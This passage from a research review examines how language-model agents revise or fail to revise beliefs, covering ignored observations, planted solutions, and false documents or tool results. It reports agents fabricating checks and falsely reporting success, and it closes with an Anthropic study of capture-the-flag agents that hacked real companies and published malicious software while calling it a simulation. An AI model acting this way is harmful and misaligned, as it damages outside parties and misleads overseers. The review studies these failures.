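To test whether agents overlooked the observation because the history was long, Wang and colleagues cut the history to the two most recent turns, which included the observation. Belief inertia persisted in 95% of the cases, so the length of the history explains few of these failures. The agents may still have failed to register the observation. An experimenter could check this by also asking whether the latest message mentioned a knife. An agent that said yes but still denied that there was a knife on the table would have failed to revise its belief.

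### Supplying the true state

Wang and colleagues next tested whether the wrong belief was limiting these agents' performance. In the same cases, they followed the observation with a description of the environment's true state. The average True Belief Value became positive for both kinds of agent, and both completed more of their tasks.

This result is evidence against the explanation that the agents had the right belief but failed to act on it. Once the probe showed a correct belief, the agents could often identify the right action. Wang and colleagues conclude that the failure to update beliefs is the main bottleneck in these cases. They therefore built Estimate-Verify-Update, a method in which the agent writes out its expectations and checks them.

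However, the added description repeated the neglected fact, which would help an agent that had missed it the first time, and may also have included other useful facts about the environment. A fairer comparison would repeat only the neglected observation in one group of runs and supply the full state in another. The probe's improvement is also unsurprising, because the researchers had just given the model the answer.

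### How often neglect occurs

The paper reports separately how many ALFWorld runs contained at least one instance of observational neglect.

| Agent | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no further training | 10% | 20% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7% | 77% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7% | 70% |

Among the trained agents, neglect was ten or eleven times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. Run length may account for some of this difference, because failed runs are often longer and so give the agent more observations to neglect. Expert runs in ALFWorld take about eight turns on average. If the chance of neglect were the same on every turn, and 7% of eight-turn runs contained neglect, then about 30% of 40-turn runs would contain it. Length could therefore explain a good part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

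Neglect accounts for a much smaller share of failed runs among prompted agents, but this doesn't show that training causes neglect. In Wang and colleagues' main experiments, the prompted agents used DeepSeek V3.2, a large model, while the trained agents used Qwen models with 1.7 or 3 billion parameters. If the same split applies to the neglect figures, the two groups differ in model size as well as training. Prompted agents may also fail for other reasons, such as choosing a poor plan, which would lower the share of failures that involve neglect.

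### Comparing updates with Bayes' rule

The True Belief Value measures whether a belief is right, but not whether the agent updated it by the right amount. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) measured the size of updates in games where they could calculate, or at least estimate, the correct one. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in repeated two-player games, a three-player version of a simple poker game, and The Chameleon, a word game in which one player hides that they don't know the secret word.

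They measured the model's verbal beliefs by asking it, and its internal beliefs by training a linear readout to predict the hidden fact from the model's internal activity just before it chose an action. Internal beliefs were more accurate than verbal ones for four of the five hidden facts they examined. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, for which they had to use a different kind of readout.

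As with recurrent networks, the readout might do the inference itself, so Sobotka and colleagues trained an equally simple predictor on the raw observations. This predictor estimated how often an opponent chose each action nearly as well as the internal readout did, but it stayed near chance at identifying which of two described types the opponent was. The model must have done some of the inference about the opponent's type before the readout.

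To assess updates, they used the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC), which they adapted from earlier work on output probabilities. In one version of the repeated game, the prompt describes two types of opponent. Type 1 chooses action A 28% of the time, and type 2 chooses it 63% of the time. When the opponent chooses A, the likelihood ratio is 0.63 ÷ 0.28 = 2.25 in favour of type 2. An agent with a belief of 0.50 should therefore move to 0.69. In terms of log odds,

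expected update = log(2.25) = 0.81

observed update = log odds after the move − log odds before it

The BCC for a given round is the correlation between the observed and expected updates across many games. A value of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and a value near 0 means the agent's updates are barely related to the evidence.

Like mutual information, the BCC can't show whether an agent overweights its prior, because an agent that always updated half as much as it should would still have a BCC of 1. Sobotka and colleagues therefore also fitted a line through the updates. A slope of 1 means the updates are the right size on average, and a slope below 1 means they are too small.

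Internal beliefs initially followed Bayes' rule fairly closely. Their BCC fell below half its initial value by round 10 of the repeated games and by turn 3 in poker and The Chameleon. In the repeated games, the slope for Llama 3.1 70B began near 1 and then dropped below it, meaning that the model kept updating in the right direction but by less than the evidence justified. The slope also fell in the other games and models. Verbal beliefs were less coherent from the start and became even less so.

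This is clearer evidence of overweighting than the ALFWorld cases, because Sobotka and colleagues included ordinary games and compared the updates with a stated Bayesian reference. The reference is most reliable in the repeated games, where the prompt gives the opponent's probabilities. In the other two games, the researchers estimated the likelihoods by asking how the opponent's model would act with each possible card or identity, so the BCC there measures how well a model's beliefs fit its own predictions of play, which may be poor.

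Stubbornness could explain the shrinking updates, but so could tracking the share of A moves instead of adding up the evidence. Another A raises the share from 0.50 to 0.60 if two of the first four moves were A, but only to 0.53 if seven of the first 14 were. The correct update is 0.81 in both cases, so an agent that based its belief on the share alone would seem more and more reluctant to change its mind. Sobotka and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

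In round 15 of the repeated game, a readout learned to recover the opponent's first and latest moves from Llama's internal activity much faster than the moves in the middle. A contradicting observation may therefore have less influence in the middle of a long interaction than at either end.

Beliefs also became less accurate when interpreting the evidence took more steps. When the prompt gave each type's probabilities, the larger models identified the opponent's type with over 75% accuracy. When the probabilities also depended on whether a round was "red" or "blue", accuracy fell below 65%. When the models had to derive each type's strategy from a table of payoffs, accuracy was sometimes close to chance. An agent may accept a plain statement that contradicts its belief but fail to revise the belief when it has to infer the contradiction.

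### From belief to action

Sobotka and colleagues also tested whether the models acted on their beliefs. In the repeated games, they calculated the best action given each model's decoded belief about the opponent's strategy and compared it with the action the model took. Following the belief would have earned more in about 95% of games. Llama's play closed only 34% of the gap between random and optimal play, and acting on its decoded beliefs would have closed 96% of the remaining gap.

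They then changed the model's beliefs by adding a vector to its internal activity, in the direction the readout associated with a particular belief. In the repeated games, this brought the model's choices closer to the intended ones in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. For gpt-oss 20B in poker, the intervention did about as well as chance. The beliefs therefore influence the models' actions, but not much. The actions may also depend on a more complicated representation that the readout only partly captures.

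Some of the failures came from a bias toward the action labelled A and were unrelated to the opponent. Models often chose A with a probability above 0.9 when their beliefs favoured it, but chose B with a much lower probability when their beliefs favoured B. The bias stayed with the letter A when the researchers changed the order of the options.

Writing a model's internal beliefs into its prompt changed its actions more than the same beliefs did internally and reduced the bias towards A, but it didn't consistently raise the model's payoff. In ALFWorld, by contrast, adding the true state to the history helped. One difference is that the text added in ALFWorld was always true. Another is that knowing where the knife is almost determines the next action, whereas an agent that knows its opponent's strategy still has to compare expected payoffs.

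A model can also act well without a readable belief. When the two types differed only in their payoffs, Llama chose the best action 94% of the time, even though the opponent's type was hardest to decode in that condition. The model may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves without working out the type, in which case an experimenter who judged only its actions would overestimate what it had inferred.

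These models had to reply with an action without first writing out any reasoning. Newer models may do better. Sobotka and colleagues report that for GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between belief and action largely closed in games with two actions but reopened in games with three.

### An experiment that found overreaction

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, found the opposite problem. They had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose experiments. In one task, the model had to find the combination of base, ligand, solvent, concentration and temperature that gave the best result in a chemical reaction. In each of ten rounds, it proposed a small batch of combinations and received their results from a table of known measurements.

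The researchers varied how much the models could use their existing knowledge. One prompt gave the real chemical names and properties. Another generally kept the properties but replaced the names with labels such as "ligand_1". A third removed the chemistry and asked the models to choose among things like cars, trees and birds, but kept the same underlying results.

The researchers measured the agents' beliefs on six datasets. A separate model, GPT-5-mini, read each agent's reasoning and estimated how likely the agent thought each option, such as a particular ligand, was to belong to the best combination. As a check, the researchers also estimated beliefs from the options the agents chose, and the two estimates had a correlation of 0.76.

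They had no exact Bayesian update to compare with these beliefs, so they used the fact that a rational agent doesn't expect its next update to raise or lower its belief on average. If an agent with a belief of 0.60 expected the next result to raise that belief to 0.70 on average, its belief should already be 0.70. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. The property gives two tests that don't require knowing the correct answer.

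The excess-movement statistic, which Akke and colleagues took from work in economics by Augenblick and Rabin, compares how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty they remove:

movement = sum of the squared changes in the probabilities

uncertainty = 1 − sum of the squared probabilities

Z = average movement − average reduction in uncertainty

In the tiger problem, the first reading moves the belief in "left" from 0.50 to 0.85 and in "right" from 0.50 to 0.15. The movement is 0.35² + 0.35² = 0.245. Uncertainty also falls by 0.245, from 0.50 to 0.255, so Z is zero.

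A single update can still have a nonzero excess. If the second reading contradicts the first, the belief returns to 0.50. The movement is 0.245 again, but uncertainty rises by 0.245, so the excess is 0.49. If the second reading agrees with the first, the excess is about −0.17. Agreement is about three times as likely as contradiction, so the average excess is zero. A positive average over many updates means that beliefs swing more than the evidence justifies, and a negative average is a sign of entrenchment.

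The Martingale score, which He and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures whether beliefs predict their own changes. It is the slope of the line

change in belief = slope × current belief + constant

Suppose beliefs of 0.9 drift up by 0.05 on average, and beliefs of 0.1 drift down by 0.05. The slope is

(0.05 − (−0.05)) ÷ (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.10 ÷ 0.80 = 0.125

A positive slope like this is a sign of entrenchment, because the agent becomes surer of whatever it already believes. If high beliefs drifted down and low beliefs drifted up by the same amounts, the slope would be −0.125, a sign that earlier updates were too large.

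Errors in measuring beliefs can make a rational agent appear to overreact. If the agent's belief stays at 0.80 but the judge reads it as 0.90 and then as 0.80, the agent seems to have corrected an extreme belief. Akke and colleagues corrected both measures for these errors. In a simulation of a perfectly rational agent with noisy measurements, the uncorrected Martingale score was −0.035 and the corrected score was 0.002, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The correction worked similarly well for excess movement.

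After the correction, the language models still had positive excess movement and negative Martingale scores at every step with all three prompts, a sign of overreaction, the opposite of entrenchment. Beliefs moved about three times as much after the first batch of results as in later updates. Estimates based on the agents' choices led to the same conclusion.

The correction assumes that the errors average out and are unrelated from one step to the next, which might not hold if the judge systematically exaggerates. The estimated beliefs were clearly overconfident compared with the true results, and Akke and colleagues couldn't tell whether the agents or the judge caused this. If the judge tended to rate mild preferences as strong ones, some of the apparent overreaction could come from the measurement.

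Both tests also fail to detect the most extreme form of inertia, a belief that never changes. Such a belief has no movement, no reduction in uncertainty and a slope of zero, so an agent that never updates gets the same scores as a rational one. This doesn't undermine the finding of overreaction, since the measured beliefs moved a lot, but a score of zero on these tests wouldn't show that an agent responds to evidence.

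### Why the results differ

The studies differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| | Household game | Strategic games | Biochemical experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | An accurate description that settles the question | A series of moves, each mildly informative | A few results from a large set of possibilities |
| Cases | Chosen because neglect had occurred | Sampled games | All runs on six sets of data |
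| Training on the task | Supervised or reinforcement learning | None | None |
| Source of the belief | Yes-or-no logits | Internal activity and direct answers | Written reasoning and choices |
| Standard | The true state | Bayes' rule | Unpredictable updates |
| Result | Beliefs stay wrong | Updates become too small | Beliefs move too much |

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies examined different cases. An agent could overreact on average and still ignore a particular observation completely. Wang and colleagues looked only at cases where the agent ignored an observation, whereas Akke and colleagues averaged over all updates, so occasional failures of this kind would hardly show.

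The strength of the evidence may explain more. Akke and colleagues cite earlier work in which people overreacted to weak signals and underreacted to strong ones, and language models also overreacted to weak signals. Suppose an agent treats every observation as if it had a likelihood ratio of 3, so that a belief of 0.10 rises to 0.25. If the true ratio is 1.5, the correct belief is 0.14, and the agent has overreacted. If the true ratio is 100, the correct belief is 0.92, and the agent has underreacted. The same habit would make an agent overreact to a few chemical results and update too little after a conclusive description of a table.

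This can't be the whole explanation, because agents in the strategic games updated by about the right amount early on and too little later, even though individual moves were no more informative later than at the start. The length of the interaction seems to matter too. Akke and colleagues also found the largest updates at the start, but their agents kept overreacting in later rounds.

The researchers' explanation is that language models rely heavily on whatever is in their context. The agents in their experiments proposed combinations close to ones they had already tested, even when they said they wanted to explore. When the researchers removed the table of past results and left the agents with a statistical tool, the agents chose less familiar combinations. In a household game, the context also includes the agent's own plans and mistaken thoughts. Relying too much on context could therefore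 make a model overreact to results in the experiments and stick to its own earlier reasoning in the game. Neither study tested this directly.

According to Akke and colleagues, He and colleagues found entrenchment when models reasoned repeatedly about real events or academic papers without receiving new data. Measurement errors probably didn't cause that result, because such errors push the Martingale score towards overreaction. So the biochemical study shows that entrenchment isn't universal among language models, but it doesn't rule it out in other settings.

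### Does reinforcement learning change inertia?

Only the ALFWorld study compares agents trained by reinforcement learning with agents trained another way on the same tasks. Both kinds showed belief inertia in the selected cases, and both improved when given the true state. Neglect appeared in 70% of failed runs by the agents trained with reinforcement learning and 77% of failed runs by those trained with supervised fine-tuning. If each figure came from 100 failed runs, a difference this size could easily be due to chance.

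Reinforcement learning may still reduce neglect overall by reducing failures. On familiar kinds of ALFWorld tasks, the 3-billion-parameter agent succeeded 65.7% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 83.6% of the time after GRPO. If the frequencies of neglect apply to these agents, neglect would occur in about 31% of all runs after fine-tuning and 17% after GRPO. These estimates are rough because they combine figures that may come from different agents. They also don't show that the agents became better at revising beliefs, since the agents may instead have learned routines that lead to fewer surprises.

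The agents have only a limited incentive to improve, because Wang and colleagues used environments that give a reward of 1 for completing a task and 0 for failing, regardless of what the agent overlooked.

The other studies provide little evidence about reinforcement learning itself. Sobotka and colleagues compared base versions of Qwen3 with instruction-tuned versions, which are trained further to follow instructions. Both showed similar patterns of accuracy in forming beliefs, but the comparison didn't test how they updated those beliefs or isolate reinforcement learning from other training. Akke and colleagues cite evidence that reinforcement learning helps language models act on what they know in slot-machine tasks, but an agent could get better at acting on its beliefs while remaining just as slow to change them.

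A direct test would give a model identical histories before and after reinforcement learning, each ending in a contradicting observation, and compare both versions' updates with the same reference. Wang and colleagues instead collected neglect cases from the agents after training, so their comparison can't separate a change in how an agent revises its beliefs from a change in the situations it gets into. The evidence shows that belief inertia can persist after reinforcement learning, but not whether reinforcement learning makes it stronger or weaker.

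## Planted information and failure records: evidence that agents see and do not use

The 100 cases used to probe ALFWorld agents for belief inertia were all ones in which the agent had already ignored an observation, so they can't show how often agents ignore useful information. Researchers can measure this by planting useful information where agents will come across it and counting how many use it. They can also read records of failed runs and look for evidence the agent saw but didn't use.

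### Solutions left in the environment

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions to agents' tasks in three benchmarks: Terminal-Bench (jobs on a Linux command line), SWE-Bench Verified (real bugs in software projects) and AppWorld (everyday chores such as sending messages through simulated apps). In the first two, they put a file called solution.sh in the agent's working directory. In AppWorld, they added a command whose help text read "returns the complete solution to this task".

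Each model made ten attempts at every task. An attempt counted as finding the solution if the file or notice appeared in the agent's context, and as using it if the agent then issued a command that referred to it.

| Model | Terminal-Bench: found / used | SWE-Bench: found / used | AppWorld: found / used |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 81% / 37% | 98% / 17% | 98% / 0.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 79% / 50% | 53% / 6% | 100% / 0.3% |
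| Command A Reasoning, fine-tuned on terminal tasks | 80% / 50% | 94% / 15% | 91% / 6% |

The "used" measure is generous because it would count an agent that opened the file and then disregarded it. The planted solutions raised gpt-oss-120b's success rate from 44.5% to 55.9% on Terminal-Bench, but only from 40.5% to 43.1% on AppWorld.

"Found" also overstates what the agents did, especially in AppWorld. The prompt there required the agent to list the available commands before starting, so nearly every agent received the notice. In one run, the agent copied out a list of eleven apps that included "solution", then went straight on to the phone app.

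These experiments test whether an agent notices and investigates relevant information that it wasn't looking for, which Engländer and colleagues call environmental curiosity. This is broader than belief revision. A knife on the table contradicts the belief that there is no knife there, but a planted solution contradicts at most the assumption that the agent has to work out the answer itself.

### What changes the rate

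More reasoning increased the use of discovered solutions on two of the benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used 18% of the solutions it found at low reasoning effort, 37% at medium and 46% at high. On AppWorld, it used almost none at any setting.

More explicit instructions also helped. The model used the solution in 23% of Terminal-Bench attempts with a basic prompt, 29% when told to explore the environment first, and 37% when told that it must investigate every file it discovered. Engländer and colleagues used this last prompt for their main Terminal-Bench results, so even the agents in the table had been instructed to open the file.

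Giving agents a file editor in addition to the command line made them less likely to use the solution. On SWE-Bench, gpt-oss-120b's rate of using it fell from 16% to 8% in one agent program, SWE-agent, and from 17% to 11% in another, Terminus. The paper's summary that removing the editor "roughly doubles" the rate fits SWE-agent better than Terminus. The editor also raised the agents' success rates. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with an editor start editing before examining their surroundings.

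To study the effect of training, they fine-tuned one model on different sets of tasks. On AppWorld, the version trained on AppWorld tasks succeeded more often on a single attempt than the version trained on a broader range of terminal tasks (44% against 35%), but it used the planted solution less often (3.7% against 6.3%). On SWE-Bench, however, a version trained on similar software tasks used the solution more often than the version trained on terminal tasks (21% of attempts against 15%), though this comparison comes from a single training run.

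The training data came from successful runs by another model, and the researchers kept only the shortest success for each task. This probably removed many examples of an agent looking at something it didn't need. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning strengthens the same habit, but they tested only supervised fine-tuning.

### Neglect or avoidance?

An agent might leave a planted solution alone because it regards using it as cheating. That would be a deliberate and arguably good choice, so it shouldn't count as neglect.

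Engländer and colleagues looked for deliberate avoidance in the agents' written reasoning. They had GLM-4.7 classify attempts in which the agent found the solution but never used it, based on the agent's reasoning in the three turns after each sighting. For gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench, the reasoning didn't mention the solution in 50% of these attempts, and mentioned it without a plan to look at it in 45%. It included a stated preference for the agent's own approach in 5%, and a stated suspicion of a trap in none. On SWE-Bench, the reasoning of both models they analysed didn't mention the solution in more than 96% of such attempts.

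The classifier had no category for cheating, so it would probably have put a remark such as "using this would be cheating" in the category for preferring one's own approach, which never accounted for more than 5% of cases. Stated concerns about cheating can therefore explain few of the failures. But a model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced it, and the 45% of attempts in which the agent mentioned the file and gave no reason for moving on fit either explanation.

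When the researchers put the Terminal-Bench solution in README.md, agents used it in 37.5% of attempts, almost exactly the rate for solution.sh. Agents often open README files, and one that avoids cheating has no obvious reason to avoid them. The similar rates therefore make it less likely that the word "solution" was putting agents off.

Engländer and colleagues also showed that the agents could use the solutions. When gpt-oss-120b received a message at the moment of discovery with instructions to reflect on whether anything it had seen might be relevant, its rate of use rose from 37% to 53%. When the task prompt included instructions to find and run the file, the rate reached 95%, and the agent completed 82% of its tasks. However, an agent worried about cheating could read either message as permission, so these increases don't distinguish between the two explanations. Neither does the increase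 with more reasoning, since an agent that reasons longer might conclude that "investigate every file" allows it to read this one.

An agent may also have skipped the file because it assumed the file was somebody's failed attempt, but that would be a poor reason not to look. Successful gpt-oss-120b runs on Terminal-Bench took 26 turns on average. If a correct solution would save 20 of them, using one turn to read the file is worthwhile whenever the chance that the file is correct exceeds 5%.

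A cleaner experiment would plant equally useful information that agents could use without anyone calling it cheating, such as a note with the new address of a service the agent needs. If agents ignored the note as often as the solution, avoidance of cheating would be a poor explanation for either result.

### Contradicting evidence in failed runs

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analysed 95 failed runs by six systems in which several language-model agents work together, without planting any information. Most of the runs came from Who&When, a public collection of failed attempts at research questions, and seven came from a second collection, MAD. The researchers excluded the longest records and coded the rest in batches, without selecting for content, until their budget ran out. They covered slightly less than half of the 203 available runs.

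Claude, a language model, coded the runs. A separate instance read each run in full and filled in 38 fields. These included where the earliest error behind the failure occurred, whether anything contradicted that error before the failure became visible, and what the agents did about that evidence. Contradicting evidence appeared before the failure in 68 of the 95 runs (72%).

| What happened to the evidence | Runs |
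|---|---|
| An agent acted on it | 7 |
| An agent received it but never mentioned it | 41 |
| An agent acknowledged it and carried on unchanged | 19 |

In the one remaining run, presumably no agent saw the evidence. In one of the 19 runs where an agent acknowledged the evidence, an agent assigned to check the work noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

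In the 41 silent cases, the agent may have failed to register the observation, or it may just as easily have registered it and given it too little weight. The other 19 cases are more informative because those agents had registered the evidence, so the failure came later, either in revising the belief or in acting on the revised belief.

An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 29 runs, and some response followed in 34, usually a new plan or another attempt. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that none of these responses fully removed the error and that only four removed part of it.

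New plans typically changed the next action but kept the false belief that had caused the trouble. In Magentic-One, one of the systems, a coordinating agent records progress and can detect when the team is going in circles. From a loop, the coordinator can infer that the current actions aren't working, but not which assumption is wrong. Suppose it has wrongly noted that a web page lists a gym's opening hours. After several failed searches, it may plan to scroll further or send a different agent to the page. Both plans rely on the false note, so the team keeps searching a page that doesn't list the hours.

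The study's main weakness is that no human coded the same runs for comparison. As a partial check, the researchers compared their results with human labels in Who&When that mark the decisive mistake in each run. The coded start of the error was within one step of the labeled mistake in 59% of runs. This supports the coding of where errors began, but doesn't test whether the evidence was really contradictory or ignored. A coder who knows that a run failed may also find the warning signs more obvious than they were at the time. The coding also records only whether evidence contradicted a belief, not how strongly, so some agents may have been right to keep their beliefs after a single weak sign.

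In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in Who&When, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of those 26 runs, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Some of those agents might have used the evidence if they had been able to continue.

### Why failures can't give a base rate

These runs can't show how often agents ignore contradicting evidence, because agents that use such evidence tend to succeed and so drop out of the sample.

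Suppose agents encounter contradicting evidence in 1,000 runs. They act on it in 900, of which 10 fail for other reasons, and ignore it in 100, of which 75 fail. A researcher who collects only the 85 failures will find that the agents ignored the evidence in 75 of them, or 88%. Wang, Wen and colleagues found the same percentage, but these hypothetical agents ignore the evidence in only 10% of all runs.

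The sample also can't show how much harm neglect does, because that requires knowing how often agents ignore evidence and still succeed. The ALFWorld study avoided this problem by counting neglect in successful runs too. Engländer and colleagues also avoided it in their work with planted solutions by counting every attempt, whether it succeeded or not.

### False documents against correct knowledge

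Agents can also make the opposite mistake and give up a correct belief because of a false document. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested this with 86 questions in health, psychology and economics that all five models answered correctly at least 80% of the time. They then gave the models documents arguing for a wrong answer.

In a multiple-choice test, the models usually adopted the wrong answer, and only about a third of responses pointed out the conflict. Models that pointed it out were much more likely to keep the right answer. Gemini and two open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) often noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the answer. The models were best at resisting documents from FaithEval, a 2025 benchmark by Ming and colleagues that includes plainly counterfactual claims, so a document's plausibility seems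 to matter a great deal.

In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) measured both kinds of error. They wrote one true and one false passage for each of 1,827 questions about events before the models' training cutoffs. In the baseline prompt, they told the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to give the answer it believed if the two conflicted. In a second prompt, "Verify", they told it to check the passage's reliability, then either answer from the passage or decline.

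| Model | False answer adopted: baseline | False answer adopted: Verify | Correct with true passage: baseline | Correct with true passage: Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43% | 75% | 92% | 63% |
| o4-mini | 34% | 87% | 86% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80% | 87% | 77% | 56% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% | 87% | 83% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 82% | 92% | 84% | 66% |

Verify made all five models worse in both respects. For example, when asked whom Joe Biden had nominated as health secretary in December 2020, o4-mini gave the right name under the baseline prompt despite a false passage, but gave the false name under Verify. With true passages, the models lost accuracy mostly by declining to answer, which accounted for 97.5% of GPT-5.1's lost correct answers.

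The table includes questions that the models couldn't answer unaided, where believing the passage is more justifiable. But Verify raised adoption most on questions they could answer, by 60 percentage points for o4-mini. This is partly due to the prompt's instruction to answer from the passage or not at all. That instruction acts as a prior in favour of the passage, and a model may follow it without changing its belief. Consistent with this, another prompt that warned of misleading passages and prioritised the model's own knowledge restored at least 82% of the answers that Verify had displaced.

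Smaller models seem to resist misleading passages very little. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) found that when three small models answered 2,350 questions with a misleading passage, 59.6% of the answers repeated the passage's false answer and only 4.3% were correct. However, the paper's comparison shows only that the models could answer many of the questions when given a correct passage. It does not show that they already knew the answers.

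### False results from tools

Agents choose when to call a tool, and often call one because it is more reliable than they are. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, secretly altered the results of three tools used by 14 models: a web search, a second language model that summarised documents, and a program that ran code for arithmetic. They measured how often the false content reached the final answer, then looked separately at items the model could get right without the tool.

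| Tool | False result adopted, all items | False result adopted, items the model could get right alone |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68% | 56% |
| Document summaries | 40% | 27% |
| Running code | 36% | 34% |

More capable models did better, but in a smaller search test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 still adopted the false result about half the time. On questions they could answer on their own, they did so 33% to 40% of the time.

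Adopting a false result isn't always a mistake in reasoning. Suppose a model does arithmetic correctly 93% of the time, and a working code tool is correct 99.9% of the time. When the two disagree, the odds are

(0.999 × 0.07) ÷ (0.001 × 0.93) ≈ 75

to 1 in favour of the tool. A model that trusts the tool here is applying Bayes' rule correctly with a prior that the experimenters have secretly made false, much like an agent whose sensor an attacker controls.

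This excuse doesn't cover every case. When Yang and colleagues used much larger errors, making results about 2 to 100 times too large or too small, the models still adopted 24.5% of them. A rough estimate would expose many errors of that size. When the same false numbers came from the user or appeared under a "context" heading, six of the models adopted them less than 4% of the time, compared with 40% when they came from the tool. But the models' access to tools also differed between these conditions, so the source of the numbers may not explain the whole difference.

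Many models noticed the contradiction. In the arithmetic runs where they then reported the false number, two Qwen models mentioned a conflict 88% and 96% of the time, and stated the correct number in well over half. But a model can write down the correct number without believing it, so the traces don't show whether these models failed to revise their beliefs or revised them and then didn't act on them.

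Reinforcement learning made little difference to how often models adopted false search results. Yang and colleagues trained three models with GRPO, rewarding correct answers whether the search results were true or false. Adoption fell from 83% to 81% in one model, and rose from 69% to 71% and from 67% to 68% in the others. This may be partly because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all fail, and a model that nearly always relies on the search results would produce many such groups. The training run was also fairly small.

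Wrong tool results did less damage in *ToolGate* (2026), a study of agents that work with images. The wrong results turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 43 of 309 cases (14%). This figure is approximate because a language model judged which tool results were wrong, and two rounds of its judgements disagreed on at least one label in 35% of cases.

### Correct results that models reject

Models trained with reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems with code often make the opposite mistake and trust their own reasoning over the code's result. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, had a language model audit more than 32,000 cases. Between 40% and 60% of the wrong solutions contained a conflict between the model's reasoning and the code's result, and in over half of these conflicts the model followed its own reasoning. In one problem, a model reached 18 by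 reasoning, and although its code returned the correct answer of 17, it answered 18.

Cases like this, where the tool was right and the model ignored it, made up at least 15% of the errors for every model and set of problems they analysed in detail. This is a share of errors, so it isn't comparable with the adoption rates Yang and colleagues report. For a model that gets 40% of problems wrong, that would be at least 6% of all problems.

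Models therefore trusted a code tool too much in one study and too little in the other, perhaps because the tasks differed. Yang and colleagues' models evaluated a single expression, so they had little reasoning of their own to defend. Xu and colleagues' models had usually written a long argument before the result arrived. They had also written the code, which gave them some reason to suspect a bug in it. But no model took both tests, so differences in training could also be responsible.

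### What this costs in ordinary tasks

An agent that keeps a false belief may repeat actions that can't work. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply, even though two observations had shown what it had done. Repeated steps appeared in 33 of the 95 failed runs. Yang and colleagues also found that agents often called their tools more when the results were false, which takes time and doesn't help if the next result is false too.

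Users may also receive unsupported reports of success. In 25 of the failed runs, the agent's first error was to fabricate something, such as a fact it had never looked up or a check it had never performed. Some agents passed a placeholder, such as the words "your Google Maps API key", to a tool that then reported success. In 44 runs, an agent checked the work and wrongly approved it. Even agents that have noticed a problem seldom mention it. When Yang and colleagues' models adopted a false search or code result, they warned the user in only 4% of their final answers.

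Errors also spread when agents combine tools or pass work to one another. On tasks that needed one fact and one calculation, the models Yang and colleagues tested were right more than 98% of the time with accurate tools, but 20% to 26% of the time when both tools gave false results. In a team, one agent passes its mistaken belief to the next in a message, and the second agent may treat it as independent confirmation.

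Restarting from an earlier point is a common way to recover from software faults, but it works only if that point is free of the error. In the failed runs, the first error typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that restoring the agent to just before that error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have followed the same faulty instructions.

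## A reconstructed case: agents told that the real internet was a simulation

The record of a failed run can show that an agent received contradicting evidence and carried on, but not what it would have done if the evidence had been stronger. Researchers can test this by resampling, which means restarting the model from a point in the recorded run, often with edited evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, published a resampling study of runs in which its own agents had harmed real organisations, usually while describing the systems they attacked as part of an exercise.

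### What the agents did

All the runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a machine and retrieve secret information called the flag. The prompts set no limits on where the agent could look for the flag. They also stated that the agent had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that stop released versions from carrying out cyberattacks.

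| Model | Runs | What it assumed | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | The internet it had reached was simulated | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database |
| An internal research model | 1 | The internet was a sealed replica, and nearby machines belonged to the exercise | Broke into an unrelated company's system |
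| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | The target was a real company that was part of the exercise | Downloaded and changed the company's user records |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | The machines it found belonged to the exercise | Entered an outside system and read one person's details |

Each run lasted 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic found no sign that the agents pursued any goal besides the flag or tried to hide their actions. The Opus 4.6 agent had tried to give up eight times after accidentally making its target unreachable, but the command for ending the task didn't work.

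### Two explanations from the same company

Anthropic had first described three of the incidents on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and attributed them mainly to a false belief. The agents had read that they had no internet access, so they assumed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they found were part of the exercise. Security exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target wouldn't by itself prove that the prompt was wrong. Anthropic therefore judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models.

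In September, Anthropic concluded that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what the models believed based solely on what they had written. It now identified two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, which affects a model's beliefs by leading it to interpret evidence selectively, in ways that justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. A reckless agent can cause harm even when its beliefs are accurate.

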